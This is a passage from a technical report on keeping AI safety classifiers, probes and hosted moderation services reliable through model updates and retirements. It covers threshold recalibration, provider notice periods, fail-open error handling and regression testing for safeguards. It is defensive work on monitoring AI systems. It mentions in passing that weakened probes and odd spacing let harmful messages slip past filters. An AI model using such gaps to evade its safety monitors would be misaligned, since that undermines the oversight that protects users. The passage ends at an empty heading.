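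Those averages make the repair look more precise than it will be for any one company, which gets a single set of prompts and no reshuffles. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples a given precision requires. If p is the target rate and n the number of examples, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about √(p/n) when p is small. Two standard deviations cover roughly 95% of cases, so keeping the error within a fraction r of the target means setting 2√(p/n) = rp, which gives

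n = 4/(r²p).

If the target rate is 1%, measuring it to within half the target takes 1,600 examples, and measuring it to within a tenth takes 40,000. With 1,000 examples, the margin of error is 63% of the target (r = 0.63), so the real rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. A 0.1% target needs ten times as many examples for the same relative precision.

Resetting the threshold doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, because it uses only harmless prompts. Suppose that in the invented example the update raises harmless scores by 1.3 but harmful scores by only 0.8. The stored prompts get the same scores as when everything rose by 1.3, so the company sets the same new threshold of 3.626. But the average harmful score is now 3.8, so the probe detects Φ(0.174) = 57% of harmful prompts instead of 75%.

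The Mistral update with the largest rise shows a milder version of this:

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| New model, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% |
| New model, re-set threshold | about 1% | 35.1% |

After the repair, the probe caught slightly less than it had before the update. On the second dataset, detection fell further, from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cells, detection stayed near or above its old level. A company can find out which case it is in by re-scoring labelled harmful prompts it already has, and any comparison of the two versions should include this check.

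The table also suggests that returning to 1% isn't always the right goal. If missing a harmful request would do serious damage, the company might accept more false alarms to keep some of the extra detection.

The repair needs stored prompts that the company already knows to be harmless. A company without them could use live traffic instead, and choose the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of messages as before. In Shire and Kim's tests, this worked as long as the share of harmful messages stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5%, harmful messages took up more of the highest scores and pushed the threshold up. Detection on their main Phase 1 dataset dropped to between 20% and 23%. A filter reset this way would therefore become weaker as attacks increased.

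### Where other studies agree and differ

Duan froze probes for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and personal data, on two open-weight models and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, whereas it fell that much in none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells.

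Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, which also appears in their own fine-tuning experiments. The choice of layer and task may account for part of it. Duan counted results from six fixed layers, whereas each of Shire and Kim's 18 cells uses the layer where the probe worked best. They too saw larger drops at other layers. Duan's personal-data probes also did much worse than the rest. An AUROC check is useful for finding probes that no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it can't show that a threshold still works.

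Duan's data also support the warning about detection. He reset each probe's threshold after the update so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the share of harmful prompts it caught. This is roughly the detection rate a company would get by resetting its own threshold. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median drop in that rate was 10 percentage points.

He also tested a different repair, called realignment. It runs unlabelled prompts through both models and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe can be used on them. By his AUROC standard, it fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing. Shire and Kim tried two versions of realignment in 27 cases and measured the false-positive rate instead. One version left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in 13 cases. A company that realigns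 its probe should therefore still measure the false-positive rate, and it will probably need to reset the threshold.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows that a probe can look reusable by one measure but not by another. Replacing the base model with a successor changed AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the prompts used for training and testing. But on models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the same probes at their default threshold flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The angle between the two models' "harmful" directions did not predict such problems, so it can't be used to check whether a probe still works.

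In the same study, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% in another, with no model update. The stored prompts therefore have to resemble the deployer's current traffic. An anonymous 2026 conference submission, which Shire and Kim discuss, similarly found that re-setting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. It also found that updating a base model moved a 5% threshold more than updating a model that had already been through later training. This is consistent with the difference between Shire and Kim's two phases but doesn't establish its cause.

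A more ambitious approach is to build probes that depend less on any one model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed examples. Two models may represent a question about explosives with different numbers, but in both it will probably be closer to a question about weapons than to a recipe. A probe trained on these similarities can be used on another model without new labels, and it degraded less than a standard probe after fine-tuning.

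Moving a safety probe to another model doesn't remove the need to check its threshold. Bakker and Louizos mostly report AUROC, but they found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10% false-positive rate. AUROC also fell when they moved the probes, from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset.

### How far this applies to hosted text classifiers

Shire and Kim studied open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters and make no claim about any product. They also assume that someone replaces the model but keeps the same probe. A provider that trains both the model and the probe can refit the probe before release. The risk is probably greatest for a company that runs an open-weight model with its own probe and switches to a new version because it gives better answers.

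A hosted moderation service usually reads text, so replacing the chatbot doesn't change how it scores a given message. The arithmetic applies again when the provider retrains the classifier. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, writes that retraining tends to change a detector's scores and break the products that use them. He proposes that providers do the re-setting themselves. Each new release would include a small file that converts its raw scores to a fixed scale. On that scale 0.3 always means that 1% of harmless items score at least that high, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. A deployer that blocks at 0.5 could then keep its setting through every retraining. (Calling scores calibrated, as OpenAI does for its moderation model, usually means something else, namely that a score of 0.8 stands for an 80% chance of harm.)

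Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card fraud. With a 0.1% target, the detector flagged 0.1005% of legitimate transactions that he hadn't used to build the scale. This is encouraging, but he converted the scores of only one detector, once, so the test doesn't show how well the scale holds across several retrainings or on text. The rates would also hold only for traffic like the sample the provider used to build the scale.

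If the service returns scores, deployers can act before providers adopt this. They can send the service their stored harmless prompts every week, check whether the scores have moved, and choose a new threshold in the same way as for a probe. Choosing a new threshold is easy with a score between 0 and 1 but may be impossible with Azure's four severity grades. For example, if blocking from grade 4 upwards stops 3% of harmless messages and blocking only grade 6 stops 0.2%, no setting stops 1%.

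Checking for missed attacks is harder. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) offers a partial solution for text classifiers that stay fixed while the traffic changes. Its software uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. In 100 simulated runs, each adding a category of content that wasn't in the software's training data, it always raised the alarm, but typically only once the new content made up more than a tenth of the traffic. Repair then requires newly labelled examples. Customers of a hosted service can't see its activations, so they have to find out what it misses by sending it harmful examples they have labelled themselves.

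## Retirement and forced replacement of safeguards

When a provider retires a safeguard, deployers have to move to a different classifier by the provider's deadline. How hard this is depends mostly on how much notice they get and whether their old thresholds still suit the new classifier's scores.

### OpenAI's notice periods

In November 2026, OpenAI promised these minimum periods between announcing a model's retirement and shutting it down:

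| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | Six months | None given |
| Specialized variants of GA models, and image generation models | Three months | o3-deep-research |
| Preview | Much shorter, "such as 2 weeks" | computer-use-preview |

All of these periods can shrink if safety or compliance concerns require it. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* included a promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November.

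OpenAI doesn't specify a retirement notice period for moderation models. The current one, omni-moderation, isn't a preview, so the six-month minimum may apply. But OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and could class it as a specialized variant with a three-month minimum, as it does with its Codex programming models. Deployers should plan for three months' notice until OpenAI clarifies which minimum applies.

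Even the stated notice periods aren't completely firm. In June 2026 OpenAI gave customers of gpt-image-1.5 six months' notice. By November it had added image models to the three-month group, and customers of gpt-image-2 got three months. On 14 October it also gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, although neither looks like a specialized variant. OpenAI lists no reason beside the dates. Notice for preview models has tended to exceed the minimum, and was almost three months for gpt-5.5-cyber-preview.

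OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire. The email may well reach someone who opened the account and has since changed jobs. A more dependable method is a daily script that requests OpenAI's list of models and raises an alarm when a model in use has a shutdown date.

### From text-moderation to omni-moderation

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire its text-only moderation model, text-moderation. It shut the model down on 27 October, including the snapshot text-moderation-007 and the aliases text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable. Both aliases pointed to that snapshot, according to OpenAI's page for the model. Customers who had chosen "stable" to avoid sudden changes therefore lost the model on the same day as everyone else.

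The replacement had been available since September 2024, so customers could run both for thirteen months. Some still switched very late. On 4 December 2025, 38 days after the shutdown, toddviola (2025) posted a fix for a module that connects OpenAI to Drupal, a system for building websites. The fix was a 439-byte file, with room for little more than a new model name. That may be enough for a site that uses OpenAI's built-in flags, but a site with its own thresholds has more to do.

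In May 2026, seven months after the shutdown, OpenAI's technical reference still listed text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable among the model names a program could request.

### Whether old thresholds carry over

When OpenAI launched omni-moderation, it said customers would have less trouble with thresholds in future because it had calibrated the new scores to match the probability of a violation. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it promised scores that are "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In the version for developers, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, it added that thresholds set with a previous model "should work very similarly".

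About a year later, adharbertwork described a very different experience in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*. This customer checked a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds, and text-moderation-latest had flagged about 10 of them. In tests, omni-moderation flagged about 1,000, almost half of the total. Raising the thresholds hadn't solved the problem.

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI's claim was about moving from one calibrated model to the next. The old text-moderation scores weren't on the new scale, so thresholds chosen for them had to change once. By May 2026 OpenAI had listed no successor to omni-moderation, so customers had had no chance to test the claim.

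One customer who replied to the launch post scored a single text with both models:

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Violence | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A site that blocked harassment at 0.8 would have passed this text before the switch and blocked it afterwards. Graphic violence moved in the opposite direction, so a deployer couldn't repair the thresholds by raising them all by the same amount. (One text can't show how large the shift usually is.)

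A hundredfold rise may also have other causes. Omni-moderation added two categories, for advice on wrongdoing with and without violence, and a program that blocks an item when any category is flagged would automatically start blocking items flagged in the new ones. adharbertwork may also have been reading OpenAI's yes-or-no flags, which a customer's own thresholds don't change. The post doesn't include the code, so both explanations are guesses.

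Even switching between two perfectly calibrated models can change the number of flags, because calibration determines roughly what share of the messages at a given score are harmful, but not how many messages get that score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. Model A gives every message a score of 0.1, which is calibrated because a tenth of them are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags nothing. Model B gives 100 messages a score of 0.8, and 80 of those are harmful. It gives the other 900 a score of 0.022, and 20 of those are harmful. Model B is also calibrated, but it flags 100 messages at the same threshold.

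Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of traffic. Let p₁ be the share of harmful messages in the data the provider used for calibration and p₂ the share in the deployer's traffic. If harmful messages look alike in both places, and so do harmless ones, a score s corresponds to these odds that a message is harmful:

odds = s/(1 − s) × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)].

Suppose the provider calibrated on data that was 20% harmful, and 0.5% of the deployer's messages are harmful. For a message with a score of 0.8, the odds that it is harmful are 4 × 0.00503/0.25 = 0.080, or a probability of about 7%, so most messages with that score would be false alarms. OpenAI's launch posts don't give the mix of harmful and harmless data it used for calibration, so a deployer with mostly harmless traffic can't calculate this correction and has to measure it.

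As a stopgap, another customer suggested to adharbertwork blocking an item only if OpenAI flags it and its score also exceeds the customer's own threshold. This rule can never block more than either test alone, so it would quickly reduce false alarms. The customer who suggested it acknowledged that it can also let through harmful items that one of the tests would have caught.

### The closure of Perspective

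OpenAI's customers had a successor to move to, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* mentions only that "various tools" inspired by Perspective exist. Perspective ends on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct migration support. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission has moved on to other problems.

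Jigsaw gives no current usage figures to support the point about demand. The peak of 500 million requests a day comes from Jigsaw's announcement (2021). *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, provides some sign of the shift. A reply there says that customers now use a language model to sort posts because each community can adapt it to its own rules. But one forum owner in the thread had tried Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, found it inadequate, and had no toxicity tool other than Perspective. The owner was advised to try a newer Gemini.

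Researchers depend on Perspective in a different way. Hartmann and colleagues searched for papers that use or study it and found 241. Of these, 18 were general critiques, and the rest divide as follows:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to evaluate or compare with others | 83 |
| To test language models or their inputs | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
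| To filter training data for language models | 29 |

The 140 papers in the last three groups used Perspective to do their research. A publisher can replace its comment filter, but a researcher who wants to check one of these results needs Perspective itself. Its scores had already changed under the same name, as the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts showed, and from January nobody will be able to use it to rescore text.

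Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The release includes record identifiers but not the texts, because some of the datasets restrict copying. Users have to fetch the texts from the original sources, and some of the social media posts may no longer be there.

Deployers can use this archive after the shutdown. A newspaper choosing a new comment filter could run it on the same snippets and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the differences won't show which filter is right. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a filter that scored both at 0.95 would differ on the Hindi word because Perspective had scored it too low.

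Thresholds for Perspective won't transfer to a replacement any better than those for text-moderation did. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike almost all comment sections. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A replacement that processes the whole comment may flag a long, polite complaint that Perspective would have passed because the threat came at the end.

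Customers who want to save scores for their old comments may not have enough time. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for higher quotas in February 2026. At one request a second, a customer could score about 2.6 million comments in the last 30 days, and a large newspaper's archive could easily exceed that. It would be sensible to score a random sample, plus every comment that a moderator has reviewed. Hartmann and colleagues advise storing the query date and the threshold with the scores.

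Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave its data labellers, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, set a precedent for such a handover when it moved from Meta to MLCommons, a non-profit industry body, in 2022. A published model would let a deployer keep the old filter running for as long as it needed. Without one, most customers will move to another hosted service, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's free endpoint would recreate the dependence on a single company.

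### Azure's renamed fields and retired versions

Azure AI Content Safety shows that a deployer may have to migrate even when a safeguard succeeds and leaves preview. Microsoft opened the public preview in May 2023 and made the service generally available that October. Microsoft's *Migrate from Azure AI Content Safety public preview to GA* tells customers to change the version date in every request. It also lists new names for several operations and fields, including these:

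| Purpose | Preview name | GA name |
|---|---|---|
| Add terms to a blocklist | addBlockItems | addOrUpdateBlocklistItems |
| Stop checking after a blocklist match | breakByBlocklists | haltOnBlocklistHit |
| Report matches in the reply | blocklistMatchResults | blocklistsMatch |

The last row describes the dangerous case. Suppose a games company bans a list of slurs, and its program looks for matches in blocklistMatchResults. A developer updates the version date but forgets to rename the field. The service still detects the slurs but reports them under the new name, so the program finds nothing under the old one. If the program treats a missing field as "no matches", it lets every banned word through, and each request still appears to succeed.

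The first GA version didn't last very long either. It was a year old when Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* announced, in an entry for October 2024, the end of all versions except three from September 2024. Two of those three were previews. The entry gives the effective date as 28 January 2024, nine months before the announcement. Customers had to guess the intended year, which was probably 2025. That would make the notice about three months.

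Microsoft has given customers much more time to move off Azure Content Moderator, the predecessor of Content Safety. It deprecated the service in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027, three years later. Customers still have to check what the replacement lacks. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the new service supports many languages, while the old one's classifiers work only in English. But the old service came with a ready-made list of offensive terms, and the new one doesn't. A school that relied on that list has to write its own or rely on the new service's classifiers to catch the same words.

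### Test tools retire too

A deployer who plans to compare an old safeguard with a new one also needs the testing software to remain available. In June 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Evals, its platform for running test sets against models. According to OpenAI's guide, existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October, and the platform was to shut down on 30 November.

OpenAI was also retiring models around those dates. On 14 October it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a team using Evals to choose a successor had 17 days left to edit its tests. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December, eleven days after Evals.

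OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that runs on the customer's own computers, but cboisen reports in *Deprecation notice* that they couldn't find the export button OpenAI's guide describes. A deployer can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the test prompts, correct verdicts and all past results in ordinary files, and using any platform only to run the tests. The past results matter most, because nobody can recreate them once the old safeguard is gone.

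### When a retired safeguard returns an error

A program that still calls a retired safeguard gets an error instead of a verdict. The error probably resembles the one reported in *No access to text-moderation-007*, a forum thread from before that model's retirement. The customer's request for text-moderation-stable returned status code 403 and the label "model_not_found". The cause was a fault in the account's access, which had resolved itself once before and then recurred. A deployer may therefore be unable to tell from the error code alone whether a model has been permanently removed.

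The deployer's code determines what happens next. Developers usually catch errors so that a failed check doesn't crash the product. A program might start with "flagged = false", send the message to the safeguard, and change the value to true only if the safeguard flags the message. If the safeguard returns an error, the value stays false and the message goes through. The program fails open, treating an unchecked message as harmless.

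By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library reports no violation and continues when a check can't run. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode" and gives an invalid model name as an example of a failure. A model's name becomes invalid when the model is retired. Setting raise_guardrail_errors=True makes the program stop with an exception instead.

Failing open is easier to defend for a short outage than for a retirement. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of about 36 hours that began on 1 November 2025. Even if every request had failed during the outage, a site that fails open would have gone unfiltered for 0.4% of the year, compared with 38 days, or 10% of the year, for one that kept calling text-moderation until toddviola's fix appeared. The outage began five days after the retirement, so a team that noticed errors that weekend could easily have attributed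 them to the outage and waited for it to end.

The remedy is to record three outcomes instead of two: flagged, not flagged and not checked. The program can then respond to the third according to its likely cause:

| What the program receives | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout or server error | Temporary outage | Retry briefly, then use a backup filter or hold the message |
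| "model_not_found" | Retirement or lost access | Alert a person at once and use the backup meanwhile |
| A success code with an error note inside | Azure's filter didn't run | Count the message as not checked |
| A success code without the expected field | Renamed field | Count the message as not checked and alert a person |

Products with no backup filter and too many messages to hold for review have to either block everything or pass everything. When the error is permanent, blocking has the practical advantage that customers will complain within minutes and someone will fix it.

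A deployer can test how its program will respond to a safeguard's retirement long before it happens. In a test environment, a developer can change the safeguard's model name to one that doesn't exist and send a message that the product should block. If the message gets through, the program fails open. In production, sending a known harmful test message every hour and raising an alarm when it isn't flagged would catch a retired model, a renamed field or an outage.

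### A migration sequence

The length of notice determines how much a deployer can learn before the switch. A plan might divide the time like this:

| Step | With six months' notice | With two weeks' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Weeks 1–2 | Day 1 |
| Parallel running | Weeks 3–10 | Days 2–6 |
| New thresholds | Weeks 11–12 | Days 7–8 |
| Staged switch | Weeks 13–18 | Days 9–11 |
| Old safeguard kept as a way back | Weeks 19–26 | Days 12–14 |

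The inventory lists every program that calls the safeguard, including third-party plug-ins such as the Drupal module. For each one, it records the model name, the thresholds, the fields the program reads and how the program handles errors. Searching the code for the model's name misses programs that don't name a model and get the provider's default. The inventory should also cover occasional jobs, such as a yearly scan of old comments, which could otherwise fail months after everyone thinks the migration is finished.

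During parallel running, the new safeguard runs in log-only mode beside the old one, and the program stores both sets of scores. For a site like adharbertwork's, where the old model flagged about 10 items a day, eight weeks would produce about 560 old flags to compare with the new model's scores. Five days would produce only about 50 across several categories, too few to conclude much about any one category. Parallel running has to happen before the shutdown, because afterwards only the old safeguard's stored results remain.

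Staff then read a sample of the messages on which the two safeguards disagree. If the new safeguard flags 1,000 messages a day and the old one flags 10, staff might read 200 of the messages that only the new one flagged. If 20 of those are harmful, the old safeguard was probably missing about 100 harmful messages a day, and cutting flags back to the old number would be a mistake.

The deployer can set the new thresholds on harmless messages, as it would for a probe after a model update, and check them on harmful ones. False alarms add up across categories. If each of omni-moderation's thirteen categories flags 0.1% of harmless messages, together they could flag as many as 1.3%. The deployer also has to decide how to handle categories that the old safeguard didn't have. For example, a crime writers' forum may prefer to ignore the category for advice on wrongdoing.

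In a staged switch, the new safeguard first makes the decisions for a small share of users, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. The team should assign whole accounts rather than single messages, so that no user has a sentence allowed in the morning and blocked in the afternoon. The first stage has to include enough messages to show how the safeguard performs. On a site with 2,000 messages a day, 1% of traffic is only 20 messages, so a stage of 10% or 20% makes more sense. The team should also write down in advance what would make them stop the switch, such as complaints about blocked messages doubling.

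While the old safeguard is still running, a deployer can change a single setting to return decisions to it and restore its old thresholds. This is a good reason to finish the switch well before the deadline. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but a deployer can't count on this.

After the shutdown, the team can't return to the old safeguard and needs another fallback, such as a downloaded guard model, a second provider or more human review. Reinstalling the previous version of its own software, the team's usual remedy for a bad release, also becomes risky. A version from before the migration will call the retired safeguard again, and if it treats errors as "not flagged", reinstalling it will turn the filter off.

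## How to test a safeguard for regressions

To find out what an update changed, a deployer can run the same test items through the old and new versions and compare the verdicts one by one. Comparing only the two accuracy figures misses much of the change, because a new version usually makes some mistakes that the old one didn't.

### The negative flip rate

In an invented test of 1,000 items, the old version gets 900 right and the new one 930:

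| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Suppose an update raises a safeguard's accuracy by three percentage points on a 1,000-item test, but the safeguard now gets 30 items wrong that it previously got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these cases negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test items. In this example, the rate is 30/1,000, or 3%.

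Yan and colleagues at Amazon compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. Each copy was right 78.3% of the time, but the copies differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong (the negative flip rate) without changing the accuracy. Commercial services can behave similarly. *HAPI* (2022), which tracked such services from 2020 to 2022, found that Microsoft's facial emotion recognition tool changed its answers on 3% of one dataset while its accuracy hardly changed.

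Published rates don't all use the same denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the items the old model got right, which would make the rate in the example 30/900, or 3.3%.

A very accurate new version makes few mistakes, so its negative flip rate is low. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues also report a relative rate. If the new version's 70 mistakes fell on items at random, about 90% of them, or 63, would fall on items the old version got right. The actual number is 30, so the relative rate is 30/63, or 48%.

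Providers can reduce negative flips during training. When Yan and colleagues retrained a small network normally, 6.4% of test images flipped from right to wrong. They then trained it to match the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images the old network had got right. This cut the rate to 2.4%, and the overall error rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than with normal retraining.

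### What McNemar's test can settle

McNemar's test checks whether 60 corrections against 30 new mistakes could easily be chance. It ignores the 910 items on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the update made no real difference to accuracy, each of the other 90 would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value this large only about twice in a thousand tests, so the gain in accuracy is very probably real.

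The test uses only the counts, so it can't show whether the 30 new mistakes matter. The result is the same whether the safeguard now blocks 30 harmless recipes or lets through 30 messages encouraging suicide. An update that corrects 45 items and breaks 45 others also passes.

Splitting the items into harmless and harmful ones helps a lot. The same 60 corrections and 30 new mistakes could divide like this:

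| | Corrected | Newly wrong | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 harmless items | 55 | 5 | 8.1% flagged | 1.9% flagged |
| 200 harmful items | 5 | 25 | 82.5% caught | 72.5% caught |

On the harmful items alone, the statistic is (25 − 5)²/30 = 13.3, which is strong evidence that detection got worse, even though overall accuracy went up. Someone still has to read the 25 newly missed items, because a deployer might tolerate 25 mild insults but not five messages that explain to a child how to hide self-harm.

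### Building the suite

A pharmacy chain testing the safeguard on its customer chatbot, for example, should begin with two separate samples of harmless messages. A random sample of ordinary traffic gives the false-positive rate that customers experience. A sample of messages near the safeguard's decision boundary, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, shows changes sooner. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects changes in language models by monitoring inputs on the border between two answers. It did so at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only a model's outputs.

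Staff should choose boundary messages by their content or take them from both sides of the old version's threshold. If they pick only harmless messages that the old version barely allowed, the old version has no errors on that sample, so the new version can match it but not do better.

The next part of the suite is harmful messages, sorted by category and language. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 safeguards on 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. Most categories combined handwritten prompts, prompts from existing collections and machine-generated ones. They had the generated prompts reworded so that a safeguard couldn't recognize them by the generator's style. They left out borderline content, which makes sense for comparing products but makes a suite less sensitive to small updates.

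An overall figure can hide a change in one category. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxic comments, the overall measure of change in traffic stayed below its alarm level while the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by about three percentage points. For the pharmacy, a drop in detection of Spanish messages about self-harm could likewise go unnoticed in a figure that also covers thousands of English ones. Machine translation won't always produce usable test prompts in other languages. When Waibl and colleagues translated prompts into less common languages, 74 still failed their quality check after five attempts.

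The suite also needs the safeguard's past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of core tasks and earlier failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The set should include a few variants of each failure, such as a version with typos, because an update may fix the failure for one wording but not for another.

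Testing variants of a text can catch a regression that accuracy misses. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as adding spaces, and checks whether the classifier still gives the same answer. In one update, accuracy rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of texts that kept their verdict after the extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, so this isn't evidence about safeguards. But people do use odd spacing to get past safeguards, and a variant like this usually needs no new label.

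Finally, the pharmacy should keep perhaps a fifth of the test items hidden from the provider. This is easy with a downloaded model. With a hosted one, the provider receives every item the pharmacy tests, so an item stays hidden only until its first use. The pharmacy can save hidden items for major updates and move them into the ordinary suite after use. It should also keep them out of complaints and support tickets.

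### Labels and renewal

The labels should follow the deployer's policy, since a provider may define harm differently. For BELLS-O, two researchers approved every prompt and discussed their disagreements. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist and a moderator both assign labels before either sees the safeguard's verdict.

A language model can do part of the labeling. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for Uber's customer-facing agents. A stronger model labels each message in live traffic without seeing the safeguard's decision. Reviewers then check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The sample can reveal mistakes that the model and the safeguard share.

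The wording of the labelling instructions has to stay fixed too. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the policy that a language model applies changed the pass/fail verdict on between 2.9% and 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number for the policy, changed up to 10.5% of verdicts.

Even careful labels contain mistakes. The model that Sandoval and Topcu used for labelling disagreed with human labels on 7% to 8% of items, which is more than the 3% of negative flips in the example. People only have to recheck the labels of the 90 items whose result changed. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing learned simulations, likewise treats a changed result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

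Renewing the suite makes results harder to compare, but running the current safeguard on both the old and new suites solves most of the problem. For example, a pharmacy's current safeguard might catch 90% of the harmful items in the spring suite, but only 84% in autumn, after the pharmacy replaces some items with newer, harder ones. If the next version catches 87% of the autumn suite, it is three percentage points better than the current one, even though its score is below the 90% from spring.

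Hossain and colleagues store the accepted version's outputs as the baseline for the next comparison, and a hash of the test files shows whether anyone has edited those files. If the pharmacy changes its policy and decides that a question about sleeping pills is now harmless, it can change the label and recalculate the old results from the stored verdicts without running the safeguard again.

### How many items a test needs

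A safeguard that misses 1% of harmful items has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching every item in a random sample of 300. So when a test of 300 harmful items finds no misses, the deployer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. For a test of n items with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. With 30 items the limit is about 10%, so the test provides very little assurance about a serious category.

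The pharmacy would need 7,800 harmful messages to test thirteen categories in two languages with 300 messages for each combination. It would do better to collect 300 for each combination involving the worst harms and 50 for each of the others, where the limit would then be 6%. These limits apply only to messages like those in the sample, and attackers search for messages that are different.

False positives need larger samples because they are rare. Suppose the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the pharmacy wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With a separate sample of harmless messages for each version, the size of each sample is

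n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

Sending the same messages through both versions can reduce the number needed. If the new version repeats all the old version's false alarms and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 messages are enough. If the two versions share no false alarms, the test needs about 2,350. The pharmacy can't know the overlap in advance, so 2,400 is a sensible target.

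Published evaluations are often smaller than this. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught about 74% of the 1,100 harmful prompts in BELLS-O, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 71.4% to 76.6%. Someone comparing only the headline figures could easily miss a two-point drop.

### Running an unchanged version several times

Some safeguards give different answers to the same item on different runs, so an answer can flip without any update. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. He fixed the model version, turned off random sampling and ran each test ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. On close calls, flip rates reached 30% to 40%. The tests all ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari didn't establish the cause.

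Hosted classifiers seem steadier. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 items twice to each of five hosted models that return a decision with a score. Four of the models repeated every decision and the fifth repeated 96% of them, although most scores changed slightly and one changed by 0.111. In BELLS-O, omni-moderation's detection rate varied by only about 0.1 points over five runs. The sampling error in that rate was far larger, so adding test items would have improved the estimate much more than adding runs.

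A deployer can measure this variation by running the suite five times on the current version, spread over several days in case the provider's servers behave differently under load. An item that the safeguard flags half the time will go from right to wrong in a quarter of all pairs of runs (½ × ½). Forty such items would produce about ten negative flips without any update. If a new version shows 12, that is almost no evidence of a change, but 30 would be a clear sign of one.

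Running the new version five times as well and comparing the majority verdicts removes much of the noise. This matters most for boundary items, whose verdicts vary more between runs.

### Release gates

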